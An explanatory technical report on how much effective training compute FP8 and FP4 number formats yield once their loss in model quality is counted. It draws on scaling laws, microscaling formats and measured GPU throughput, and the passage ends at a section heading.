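# How much effective training compute FP8 and FP4 add after the loss in model quality

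## Number formats, training compute and the question of net gain

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the developer chooses how many bits to use for each number. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models, in BF16, a 16-bit format. Eight-bit formats (FP8) have since become common in training, and four-bit formats (FP4) are following, because chip makers can fit more arithmetic into the same silicon when the numbers are shorter. Each halving of the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second.

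If a chip does twice as many operations per second in a format with half the bits, a developer usually gets less than twice as much training from it. Part of the work in a training run stays in the longer format and runs no faster than before. Shorter numbers are also less precise, so a model may turn out worse than one trained in 16-bit on the same text. These two factors multiply. If a developer trains 1.6 times as fast, but a 16-bit run could have matched the resulting model with four-fifths of the tokens, the gain is about 1.3 times (1.6 × 0.8).

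### What a floating-point number stores

A floating-point number is written in base-two scientific notation. It has a sign s, a mantissa m (the significant digits) and an exponent e (which sets the power of two that multiplies them), so its value is (−1)^s · m · 2^e (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision*). When the total number of bits is fixed, using more of them for the exponent widens the range between the smallest and largest numbers but leaves fewer for the mantissa, which makes the steps within that range coarser.

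Engineers abbreviate the split as ExMy, meaning x exponent bits and y mantissa bits, plus a sign bit. BF16 is E8M7 in this notation. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 covers 17.8 binades, while E5M2 covers 31.8 in coarser steps. A binade is one doubling, so the largest number in E4M3 is about 2^17.8 times the smallest positive number.

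FP4 is E2M1, with a range of only 3.6 binades, and at that size one can write down the whole format. Leaving the sign aside, it can represent eight magnitudes:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

A value of 5 must round to 4 or 6, an error of 20 per cent either way. Values below 0.25 round to zero, and values above 6 become 6.

### Why blocks of numbers share a scale factor

Many of the numbers inside a neural network are far smaller than 0.25, so rounding them directly to FP4 turns them into zero. For example, weights of 0.06, −0.023, 0.011 and 0.002 all become zero.

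The remedy is to divide the numbers by a scale factor before rounding them. The largest magnitude is 0.06, and dividing by 0.01 moves it to 6, the top of the FP4 range. The four numbers become 6, −2.3, 1.1 and 0.2, which round to 6, −2, 1 and 0. The chip stores these with the scale factor, and multiplying back gives 0.06, −0.02, 0.01 and 0, a crude but recognisable version of the original numbers.

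If the first weight is instead an outlier of 0.6, the scale factor has to rise to 0.1. The other three weights then become −0.23, 0.11 and 0.02, which all round to zero. This would happen constantly if a whole matrix shared one scale factor. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) notes that a single scale per tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) is not enough for formats below 8 bits. The fix is to cut the tensor into small blocks and give each block its own scale. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) made this idea an open standard. Its authors came from seven companies, including Microsoft, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.

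MXFP4, the 4-bit format in that standard, uses one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and that factor must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses an 8-bit floating-point scale factor for every 16 numbers and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. With smaller blocks, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer numbers, and the finer scale leaves less of the 4-bit range unused.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives an example of how much range a power-of-two scale can waste. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, the ideal scale factor is slightly above 0.5, and the next power of two is 1. With that scale, no value in the block rounds to 4 or 6, so two of the eight magnitudes go unused and the range shrinks from 3.58 binades to 2.58. In return, MXFP4 offers more efficient hardware, according to *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization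 with MXFP4* (2026).

The scale factors take up room too. By the formula in *MXCode* (2026), which divides the bits of the scale among the numbers in the block, NVFP4 costs 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 costs 4.25. (Version 1.1.0 of the MX standard, from October 2026, keeps the 32-number block and the power-of-two scale.)

Even a detail as small as how the scale factor is rounded can noticeably affect model quality. The 2023 specification suggested a conversion that in effect rounds the scale factor down, so the largest numbers in a block overflow the format. Mishra and colleagues trained an 843-million-parameter model in MXFP8, the standard's 8-bit format, and found that this rounding made its predictions worse. Rounding the scale factor up removed the problem.

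### Which parts of a training step use short numbers

A linear layer, the main component of a language model, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Each training step involves three matrix multiplications per linear layer:

- In the forward pass, the layer's input times its weights gives its output.
- In the backward pass, the error signal arriving from the next layer times the weights gives the error signal for the layer before.
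- Also in the backward pass, the error signal times the layer's stored input gives the weight gradient, from which the optimiser computes the change to the weights.

In FP8 and FP4 training, all three multiplications take short numbers as inputs, but the chip adds up the products in higher precision and outputs the result in BF16 or FP32, the 32-bit format.

The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* keeps the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, the normalisation layers, the softmax and the matrix products inside attention in their original BF16 or FP32. It also keeps the optimiser's state and a master copy of the weights in FP32. The master copy is needed because a single update to a weight is usually much smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP4 values, so most updates applied directly to FP4 weights would be lost to rounding.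 Mishra and colleagues keep nearly the same parts in higher precision when training with MXFP8.

BF16 training also mixes number formats. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes training Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, with the forward and backward passes in BF16 and a copy of the weights in FP32. A comparison of "FP8" and "BF16" training is therefore between two mixtures that differ mainly in the format of the inputs to the matrix multiplications.

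FP4 training needs more high-precision exceptions and more corrective steps than FP8 training. NVIDIA's engineers found that training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4, so they left 16 per cent of the linear layers in their 12-billion-parameter model in BF16. They also added steps that BF16 training doesn't need. One is stochastic rounding of gradients, in which 2.3 has a 70 per cent chance of becoming 2 and a 30 per cent chance of becoming 3, so that rounding errors average out instead of accumulating in one direction. Another is the random Hadamard transform, a rotation that spreads an outlier across neighbouring values before conversion to FP4. These steps take time without increasing the model's size or the amount of training data.

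Much of what is called quantisation applies only to a model's weights and does not speed up training. A developer can train in BF16 and compress the weights to 4 bits afterwards, or round only the weights during training so that they adapt to 4 bits. Both methods make the finished model cheaper to serve. But during training the activations, which are the other input to each multiplication, stay in 16 bits, so the multiplication runs at the 16-bit rate. Kumar and colleagues state explicitly that rounding only the weights does not change the cost of pretraining.

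Even experiments that run everything in low precision may not show a speed-up, because many of them only simulate the low-precision format. Mishra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,072 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, which lack MXFP8 hardware, so they converted the BF16 inputs to MXFP8 and back before each multiplication. Kumar and colleagues also simulated their formats. Simulated runs give good evidence about model quality but none about speed, so most estimates of the overall gain have to combine a quality figure from one experiment with a speed figure from another.

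### Counting operations and predicting loss

Two numbers describe the size of a training run: N, the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in each of the three matrix multiplications above. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the operations in the run come to

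C ≈ 6ND

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the products inside attention, among other things. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

The formula has no term for bit width. An FP4 run and a BF16 run with the same N and D have the same raw operation count, though the FP4 run may take far less time. Kumar and colleagues replace the formula with C = (6/16)·NDP, where P is the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. This assumes that speed is inversely proportional to bit width, and they concede that overheads make the real saving smaller.

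The other half of the problem is quality, and the usual measure of quality is loss. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced the formula that most later work builds on:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of many training runs.

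*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and produced inaccurate constants. Those constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself used 20. The refitted values are A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085, β = 0.366 and E = 1.817.

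With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974. Model size accounts for 0.081 of that, data for 0.075, and E for the rest. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by only 0.017, which is less than 1 per cent. So a seemingly negligible 1 per cent gap in loss between a low-precision run and an otherwise identical higher-precision run is comparable to the gain from doubling the data.

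The balance between the two penalties depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. A ratio of about 20 to one gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often go far beyond that because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Kumar and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter. With the constants above, such a model has a size penalty of about 0.17 and a data penalty of only 0.03. If low precision acts like a loss of parameters, it should hurt such a model more than one trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, like Chinchilla.

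Estimates based on these constants are uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B, and the colours in the original figure gave each loss only to within about 0.01. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately as the target runs get larger relative to those used for the fit. The constants also differ across architectures and datasets.

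### Effective compute and net gain

Effective compute accounts for both operations and loss. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as the compute that a developer would need to match a given performance without algorithmic improvements, and notes that any such definition requires a measure of performance. If loss is the measure and only precision changes, the effective compute of an FP8 run is the compute that a BF16 run would need to reach the same loss.

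Net gain is the effective compute a developer gets from the same chips in the same time, relative to the reference precision. If a cluster trains for 100 days in FP8 and reaches a loss that would have taken 140 days in BF16, the net gain is 1.4. A net gain of 1 means that the drop in model quality cancelled the whole speed-up, and below 1 the developer would have done better with BF16.

A figure for net gain means little unless the baseline format is stated. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares a 12-billion-parameter FP4 model with the same model trained in FP8, and an 8-billion-parameter FP4 model with the same model trained in BF16. The first comparison matters to a developer who already trains in FP8. Someone who wants the total gain over BF16 needs the second, or has to combine the gain from BF16 to FP8 with the gain from FP8 to FP4.

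A single number also doesn't show whether the gain depends on scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, lists this as a weakness of effective compute in general, because an improvement may help a large model more or less than a small one. There is some direct evidence of this for FP4. NVIDIA's engineers found that leaving the randomness out of the Hadamard transform made no visible difference in a 1.2-billion-parameter model but worsened the loss in a 12-billion-parameter model, which trained for longer.

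## The arithmetic of speed gained and quality lost

Multiplying a speed-up by the share of quality that remains, as in the earlier example of 1.6 × 0.8, gives the exact net gain under some conditions and a badly wrong one under others. To tell which conditions apply, one has to express the quality loss in the same units as the speed-up.

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, do this with two fractions. They trained small Llama-style models with the forward and backward passes in various formats, including MXFP4, and fitted this formula to the losses:

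L = (A/(eff_N·N)^α + B/(eff_D·D)^β)^γ + E

Parameter efficiency, eff_N, is the number of BF16 parameters that each low-precision parameter is worth. If eff_N is 0.85, a low-precision model with 1 billion parameters does as well as a BF16 model with 850 million. Data efficiency, eff_D, is the equivalent measure for training tokens. Both equal 1 at full precision, and if the outer exponent γ is also 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula.

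Castro and colleagues model rounding in the forward pass as lowering eff_N and rounding in the backward pass as lowering eff_D. Their reasoning is that forward-pass rounding limits what the finished model can compute, while backward-pass rounding only makes the weight updates less accurate, so the model needs more tokens to reach the same quality. This split is a modelling assumption, and later work disputes it.

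### The multiplication rule

Suppose a developer has a cluster for a fixed time. In BF16 that buys C operations, so 6ND = C. In the lower precision the same cluster gets through s times as many operations, so 6ND = s·C. (This treats s as the same for every model size.)

Now write N' = eff_N·N and D' = eff_D·D. The loss depends only on N' and D'. Multiplying both sides of the budget by eff_N·eff_D gives

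6N'D' = s · eff_N · eff_D · C

So the developer has to choose N' and D' to minimise the ordinary BF16 loss with a budget of s·eff_N·eff_D·C. A BF16 developer with that much compute would face exactly the same problem and would reach exactly the same loss. Therefore

net gain = s × eff_N × eff_D

The derivation does not use A, B or the exponents, so it holds for any loss formula, as long as precision enters only through N' and D' and the developer can choose both N and D freely.

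With a speed ratio s of 1.6 and efficiencies of 0.85 and 0.95, the net gain is 1.6 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 1.29. Low precision gives a net gain only when the product of the efficiencies, eff_N·eff_D, is above 1/s. That threshold is 0.625 at a speed ratio of 1.6, 0.5 at 2, and about 0.83 at 1.2.

The rule also shows why it helps to convert both passes. The forward pass accounts for about a third of training operations and the backward pass for two-thirds. Castro and colleagues calculate the speed-ups for an idealised chip that runs FP4 exactly twice as fast as FP8. Moving only the forward pass to FP4 makes training 1.2 times as fast, moving only the backward pass makes it 1.5 times as fast, and moving both makes it twice as fast. If the backward pass stays in FP8, an FP4 forward pass needs an eff_N above 1/1.2, or 0.83, to be worthwhile. If the backward pass is already in FP4, converting the forward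 pass raises the speed-up from 1.5 to 2, so an eff_N above 0.75 is enough.

Neither s nor the efficiencies depend on C, so the format with the highest product is best at every budget. Kumar and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own fitted law, in which eff_N is a function of the number of bits. The conclusion fails if low precision adds a loss that scale can't remove.

The best low-precision run uses a larger model than the best BF16 run on the same cluster. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted and the efficiencies above, it has 1.34 times as many parameters and trains on 1.19 times as many tokens. Kumar and colleagues also advise raising the parameter count first, but they say the token count should fall. That doesn't follow from their cost model. When eff_D is 1, the best token count changes by a factor of (s·eff_N)^(α/(α+β)), which is below 1 only if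 low precision is a net loss.

A larger model needs more memory in training, because the FP32 master weights and optimiser state grow with the number of parameters and don't shrink when the multiplications use fewer bits. But it can still be cheaper to serve, because the cost of serving a token is roughly proportional to parameters times bits. In the example, the low-precision model has 1/0.85, or 1.18, times the parameters of a BF16 model with the same loss. Served in 8 bits, it costs about 0.59 times as much per token as the BF16 model. The BF16 developer can also compress the finished model, but Kumar and colleagues found that compression does more damage the more tokens per parameter a model was trained on, and less damage to models trained in low precision.

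### When the model size or the data is fixed

Many developers can't choose N freely, because the model has to fit a certain device or serving budget. If N is fixed, low precision raises the size penalty by

A(eff_N·N)^−α − A·N^−α

and the developer can spend the extra speed only on tokens. More tokens reduce the data penalty, B·D^−β, but can't take it below zero. Once the increase in the size penalty exceeds the BF16 run's whole data penalty, no number of tokens will close the gap.

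The table applies the refitted Chinchilla formula to four well-known models, using their sizes and token counts from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The speed ratio is the same 1.6, and the efficiencies are the same 0.85 and 0.95. Net gain here is relative to a BF16 model of the same size.

| Model size and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Net gain, N fixed |
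|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70B, 1.4T) | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.25 |
| LLaMA 1 (7B, 1T) | 143 | 0.182 | 0.085 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 2T) | 286 | 0.182 | 0.066 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 15T) | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.64 |

The multiplication rule would give 1.29 in every row. For a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, low precision changes from a gain to a loss at about 205 tokens per parameter. In the Llama 3 case, the low-precision run would need three times as many tokens to match the BF16 run, but the speed-up allows only 1.6 times as many in the same time. If eff_N were below about 0.62, no number of tokens would let it match the BF16 run. These examples use assumed efficiencies, but Kumar and colleagues' law also implies that, with N fixed, the optimal precision rises with the logarithm of D/N, so a small model trained on very many tokens may be better trained with more bits.

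This result reverses if the developer fixes the cost of serving instead of the number of parameters, because halving the bits then allows twice the parameters. Castro and colleagues compare a fully FP4 run on the idealised chip with an FP8 run that has half the parameters and the same number of tokens. Moving to FP4 multiplies the model's effective size by 2·eff_N and slightly reduces the effective number of tokens. That trade suits small models trained on a great deal of text, whose loss comes mostly from their limited size, and Castro and colleagues place models such as Llama 3 in the region where FP4 is better. Whether low precision suits heavily trained models therefore depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of parameters or the cost of serving.

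If the supply of text is fixed instead, the extra speed must go into a larger model. A larger model can't recover the lost quality if the rise in the data penalty, B(eff_D·D)^−β − B·D^−β, exceeds the original size penalty, A·N^−α. With eff_D at 0.95, the rise is far below that limit. For a run like Chinchilla's, the data penalty would rise by only 0.0014, compared with a size penalty of 0.081, and the net gain would still be about 1.29. A fixed dataset becomes a serious obstacle only if eff_D is low or the model is already very large for its data.

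### Converting a loss gap into compute

Comparisons of full-size runs usually report how much higher the loss was at low precision, without fitting eff_N or eff_D. Converting that difference into compute requires knowing how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives the best split of a budget between parameters and data. N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). When these go into the loss formula, N^−α and D^−β both become proportional to the same power of C, so

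L − E ∝ C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α+β)

If the BF16 run reaches a loss of L and its low-precision twin ends up higher by a fraction g, the low-precision run has retained this fraction of its compute:

r = ((L − E) / ((1 + g)L − E))^(1/κ)

The net gain is then s × r. As a check, two Chinchilla-sized models with the efficiencies used above would differ in loss by about 0.31 per cent. The formula converts that gap into 0.805, close to the 0.8075 from multiplying 0.85 by 0.95.

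The answer depends heavily on E, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The original Chinchilla fit has E = 1.693 and κ = 0.155, while the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has E = 1.817 and κ = 0.178. For a BF16 loss of 2.0, the compute retained is:

| Loss gap | Original Chinchilla constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
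| 2% | 0.45 | 0.33 |

At a speed ratio of 1.6, a 1 per cent gap gives a small net gain with the original constants (1.06) and a net loss with the refitted ones (0.89). The two fits use much the same training runs, so they differ only because of the fitting. The refit's 0.56 is also uncertain, since it changes to 0.50 or 0.60 if E moves up or down by its standard error of 0.03 and the other constants stay the same.

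A given percentage gap in loss also takes away a larger share of compute as models improve, because L − E shrinks by a much larger proportion than L. With the refitted constants, a 1 per cent gap leaves 0.82 of the compute at a loss of 2.5, but 0.56 at a loss of 2.0. If a small experiment and a large run show the same percentage gap, the large run therefore loses a larger share of its compute.

The conversion also assumes that both runs divide their compute well between parameters (N) and data (D). *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling experiments, notes that a curve of loss against compute describes only the optimal runs and doesn't predict the loss for other combinations of N and D. This assumption matters a great deal for a model like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The formula above would turn a 1 per cent gap in loss into 0.59 of the compute, but a BF16 developer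 who kept the model at 8 billion parameters could reach the worse loss with only 0.26 of the tokens.

Both sets of constants are old fits and serve here only as illustrations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that Chinchilla's advice on the ratio of tokens to parameters holds up well, but the conversion also needs an accurate E. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer formula, in which the effects of N and D interact, that predicts better than the Chinchilla form in most of its tests. On one set of runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third as large. With such a formula, the numbers in the table would change, but the multiplication rule would still hold provided that precision acts only through N' and D'.

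### Whether precision acts on parameters, data or a loss floor

Fitted laws can disagree about which part of the formula should include the damage from rounding, because several formulas may describe the same few hundred runs about equally well. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a problem simple enough for proofs. The model predicts a number from a weighted sum of N features, each a random combination of the entries in a much longer data vector. The data vary less in each successive direction, with variance i^−a in the i-th direction for some a above 1. The model learns by stochastic gradient descent, seeing each of D examples once, with rounding at every stage of the calculation.

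Up to constant factors, they prove that the expected error is at most

σ² + 1/N_eff^(a−1) + 1/D_eff^((a−1)/a) + δ

Here σ² is noise that no model could predict, N_eff and D_eff are the effective model and data sizes, and δ is a floor that remains however large the model and dataset become.

The effect of rounding on N_eff, the model's effective size, depends on the kind of error. In floating-point formats, the error is roughly proportional to the number itself. Zhang and colleagues call this multiplicative error, and in their bound it reduces the effective amount of data and adds a floor but leaves N_eff equal to N. Integer formats have evenly spaced values, so the error is about as large for small numbers as for big ones. This additive error has the same two effects and also reduces N_eff, because it swamps the many directions in which the data vary only slightly and makes the parameters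 that would have learned from them useless. Multiplicative error doesn't do this because it shrinks along with the signal.

An upper bound alone can't show that any of this damage is unavoidable, so Zhang and colleagues also proved lower bounds. These confirm the floor and the loss of data for both kinds of error. They don't confirm the loss of model size under additive error, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a limitation of their proof technique. The height of the floor is also uncertain, because it is proportional to a measure of distortion in the upper bound but to the square of that measure in the lower one. A distortion of 0.01 could therefore mean a floor on the order of 0.01 or of 0.0001.

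If the floating-point result carried over to language models, Castro and colleagues would be wrong to count the quality lost in the forward pass as a loss of parameters. This makes no difference when a developer can choose both the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D), because only the product of the two efficiencies then affects the result. It matters a lot when N is fixed, because more data can always make up for lost data but not always for lost parameters.

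The result may not fully apply in practice, especially to FP4. The theorems assume rounding that is right on average, as stochastic rounding is, but the NVFP4 recipe described earlier uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. They also assume that rounding leaves the principal directions of the feature data unchanged. FP4 is also only partly a multiplicative format. Its lowest five magnitudes, from 0 to 2, are evenly spaced, like integers, so the smaller numbers in a block have additive error. Zhang and colleagues' simulations matched the predicted exponents closely, but with a relative squared error of only 0.001, whereas rounding a 5 to 4 or 6 in FP4 gives 0.04.

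*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a single weight to illustrate another way a floor can arise. The ideal value of the weight is 1/4, the loss is the squared distance from it, and the forward pass rounds the weight to a whole number. The best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But at 0 the gradient pushes the underlying weight up, and once it reaches 1/2 it rounds to 1, where a gradient three times as strong pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, so its average loss stays at 3/16 however long training continues.

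Kim and colleagues therefore add two constants to Castro and colleagues' formula, one for each pass, that don't shrink as N or D grows. This breaks the multiplication rule. If the constants add up to f, and L is the loss of the best BF16 run in the same machine time, the net gain becomes

((s · eff_N · eff_D)^−κ + f/(L − E))^(−1/κ)

When the model is small, L − E is large, so the second term hardly matters and the old rule is nearly right. As models improve, L − E shrinks and the floor comes to dominate. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and a floor of 0.01, the net gain of 1.29 falls to 1.12 for a run of about 3 × 10^21 operations and to 0.90 at Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23. The format breaks even near 8 × 10^22 operations, so an experiment well below that size would show a clear gain even though the format reduces effective compute at full scale.

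The best precision then rises with the budget, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues found. For a chip that runs MXFP8 at 1.8 times the speed of BF16 and NVFP4 at 3 times, Kim and colleagues' law favours switching the forward pass from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10^20 operations. By about 5 × 10^22, both passes should be in MXFP8. (These budgets count operations at their BF16-equivalent cost.)

The evidence for a floor in the forward pass is fairly good. On runs left out of the fit, the squared error of Kim and colleagues' law was 1.6 to 11 times lower than that of Castro and colleagues' law. Removing the forward floor tripled the error, while removing the backward floor raised it by only about 9 per cent. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, eff_D for an NVFP4 backward pass was 1, so the damage that Castro and colleagues attribute to less effective data appears there entirely as a floor.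 Zhang and colleagues' theorems imply that both effects should be present.

The budgets at which the best format changes are much less certain. Kim and colleagues' largest run had 0.9 billion parameters and used about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, so the predicted full switch to MXFP8 is at a budget about 300 times larger than any they tested. If the penalty shrinks very slowly with scale, it would look nearly constant over the range they tested, and FP4 would keep its advantage at larger budgets than their law predicts.

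## Measured training speed in FP8 and FP4

The worked examples above used a training speedup of 1.6 times from low precision. NVIDIA has measured almost exactly that speedup for FP4. For FP8, most measured speedups fall between 1.1 and 1.4 times, even though the chips can multiply twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

### Peak rates

A chip's peak rate in a format is the number of operations per second it would perform if its matrix units never had to wait. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists the peak rates of NVIDIA's GB200, which contains Blackwell GPUs, as twice the BF16 rate in MXFP8 and four times the BF16 rate in FP4. On the newer GB300, which contains Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the MXFP8 peak is still twice the BF16 peak, but the FP4 peak is six times the BF16 peak.

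The usual doubling of speed with each halving of bits is therefore a design choice. Six-bit numbers are another exception, since MXFP6 runs at the same rate as MXFP8 on both chips. Under Kumar and colleagues' cost model, in which speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, MXFP6 would be a third faster. On AMD's MI355X, FP4 has about twice the compute density of FP8, according to *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026).

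NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra can reach 15 petaFLOPS in NVFP4, or 15 × 10^15 operations per second. The ratios imply peaks of 5 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2.5 in BF16.

Claims of doubled throughput often refer to peak throughput, but whole training steps speed up by much less. For example, Mishra and colleagues write that MXFP8 has twice the throughput of BF16 on Blackwell systems, which matches the ratio of the peaks.

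### Training throughput

In a blog post on low-precision training, NVIDIA reports that a GPU reached 1,165 teraFLOPS (10^12 operations per second) in BF16, 1,540 in MXFP8 and 1,850 in NVFP4. An older kind of FP8, with one scale factor per tensor, reached 1,547. Since the number of operations per token doesn't depend on the format, dividing a format's throughput by the BF16 figure gives its speed ratio s, which is 1.32 for MXFP8 and 1.59 for NVFP4.

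Switching from FP8 to FP4 therefore makes training only 1.20 times as fast, although it doubles the peak rate on Blackwell. By the multiplication rule, a developer who already trains in FP8 gains from FP4 only if the FP4 run keeps more than 83% of the FP8 run's effective compute.

NVIDIA doesn't name the chip or model beside these figures. The training experiments in the same post used 8-billion-parameter models on Blackwell B200 GPUs, so the speeds probably come from a similar setup. In those experiments, which ran for 1 trillion tokens, NVFP4 gave a slightly higher loss than BF16 but similar benchmark scores.

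The NVFP4 run also used a micro-batch (the number of sequences a GPU processes at once) of four instead of two, which was possible because 4-bit tensors take up less memory. Larger micro-batches often keep a chip busier, so some of the 1.59× speedup may come from the larger micro-batch rather than faster arithmetic. That is still a benefit of FP4 if the larger micro-batch would not fit in memory in BF16, but the figure is harder to apply to models that have memory to spare.

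Blackwell's FP4 peak is about 10 petaFLOPS, two-thirds of Blackwell Ultra's at the same clock speed. The GPU ran at about 47 per cent of its 2.5-petaFLOPS peak in BF16, 31 per cent of its 5-petaFLOPS peak in MXFP8 and 19 per cent of its 10-petaFLOPS peak in NVFP4. Training can get faster even when utilisation falls by more than half.

Three groups outside the chip companies have compared FP8 with BF16. *µnit Scaling* (Narayan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on NVIDIA's H100, a chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. It redesigned the network so that values stay near a known size, which allows constant scale factors to replace those computed during training. On 64 GPUs, its FP8 training was 25 to 33 per cent faster than BF16, but only 1 to 6 per cent faster than FP8 with NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, which computes scale factors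 during training. *µnit Scaling* left out some of that library's optimised modules to keep the comparison equal.

The paper describes the quality of its FP8 models as equal to that of BF16 models, but their final training loss was about 0.01 higher at all four sizes. At 13 billion parameters, the loss was 2.119 in FP8 and 2.108 in BF16, a gap of 0.5 per cent. With either set of Chinchilla constants, such a gap would be equivalent to losing 15 to 19 per cent of the compute, which is more than half of the speed gained. Conventional FP8 models had almost no gap up to 7 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter one failed to converge.

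Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, also ran attention in FP8. This made training diverge with every existing architecture they tried, so they designed a family called FOG that keeps outliers small. On GH200 chips, which contain Hopper GPUs, FOG models trained 15 to 18 per cent faster than a BF16 Llama model at 1.5 billion parameters and 36 to 40 per cent faster at 8 billion.

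Those figures include the effect of the new architecture. A more ordinary Llama model, with a modified activation function and BF16 attention, gained 18 per cent at the smaller size and 34 per cent at the larger one. FP8 attention and the redesign together therefore added at most 6 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter FOG models came within about a point of the BF16 model's average benchmark score after 125 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter models matched the BF16 loss, but were trained on only 20 billion tokens.

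Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) report the smallest gains, in *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*. They continued training two Qwen2.5 models and measured 4 to 11 per cent more throughput at 1.5 billion parameters and 13 to 19 per cent more at 7 billion. They also trained the smaller model in BF16, and its loss curve was nearly indistinguishable from the FP8 curve over 160 billion tokens. Their timings of the forward and backward passes imply larger speed-ups, of 1.07 to 1.28 times. The throughput figures may also include other work, such as the optimiser's update.

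### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, relates the speed-up of a whole task to the speed-up of one part. Let a BF16 training step take one unit of time, and let q be the share of it spent on the multiplications that low precision accelerates. If these run r times as fast, their time falls from q to q/r, and the remaining 1 − q stays the same. Therefore

s = 1/((1 − q) + q/r)

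Solving the formula for q gives q = (1 − 1/s)/(1 − 1/r). NVIDIA's MXFP8 result, with r = 2, implies a q of 0.487, and its NVFP4 result, with r = 4, implies 0.494, so a q of about 0.49 fits both speeds. This agreement supports the inference that the chip was a Blackwell, because the NVFP4 result would imply a q of 0.44 on a Blackwell Ultra, where r = 6.

| Measurement | GPU | Format | Speed ratio | Implied q |
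|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, probably 8B | probably B200 | MXFP8 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| NVIDIA, probably 8B | probably B200 | NVFP4 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Narayan and colleagues, 1B–13B | H100 | FP8 | 1.25–1.33 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 1.5B | GH200 | FP8 | 1.15–1.18 | 0.26–0.31 |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 8B | GH200 | FP8 | 1.36–1.40 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B | not stated | FP8 | 1.04–1.11 | 0.08–0.19 |
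| Wang and colleagues, 7B | not stated | FP8 | 1.13–1.19 | 0.23–0.31 |

These values are estimates of where the time went, not direct measurements. The formula assumes that converting numbers to the shorter format takes no time and that the multiplications reach the full peak ratio, so an error in either assumption changes q. NVIDIA's two speeds would also fit a step with 59 per cent of its time in multiplications if conversion added 5 per cent in FP8 and 7 per cent in FP4. The close match between 0.487 and 0.494 is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run kept more layers in BF16, which lowers q, and had a larger batch, which probably raises it.

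Even so, under the formula, a higher peak rate alone can do little to speed up training. With q at 0.49, infinitely fast multiplications would make training only 1.96 times as fast. Moving from the fourfold FP4 peak of GB200 to the sixfold peak of GB300 raises s from 1.58 to 1.69, so a 50 per cent higher peak rate makes training only 7 per cent faster.

### Where the rest of the time goes

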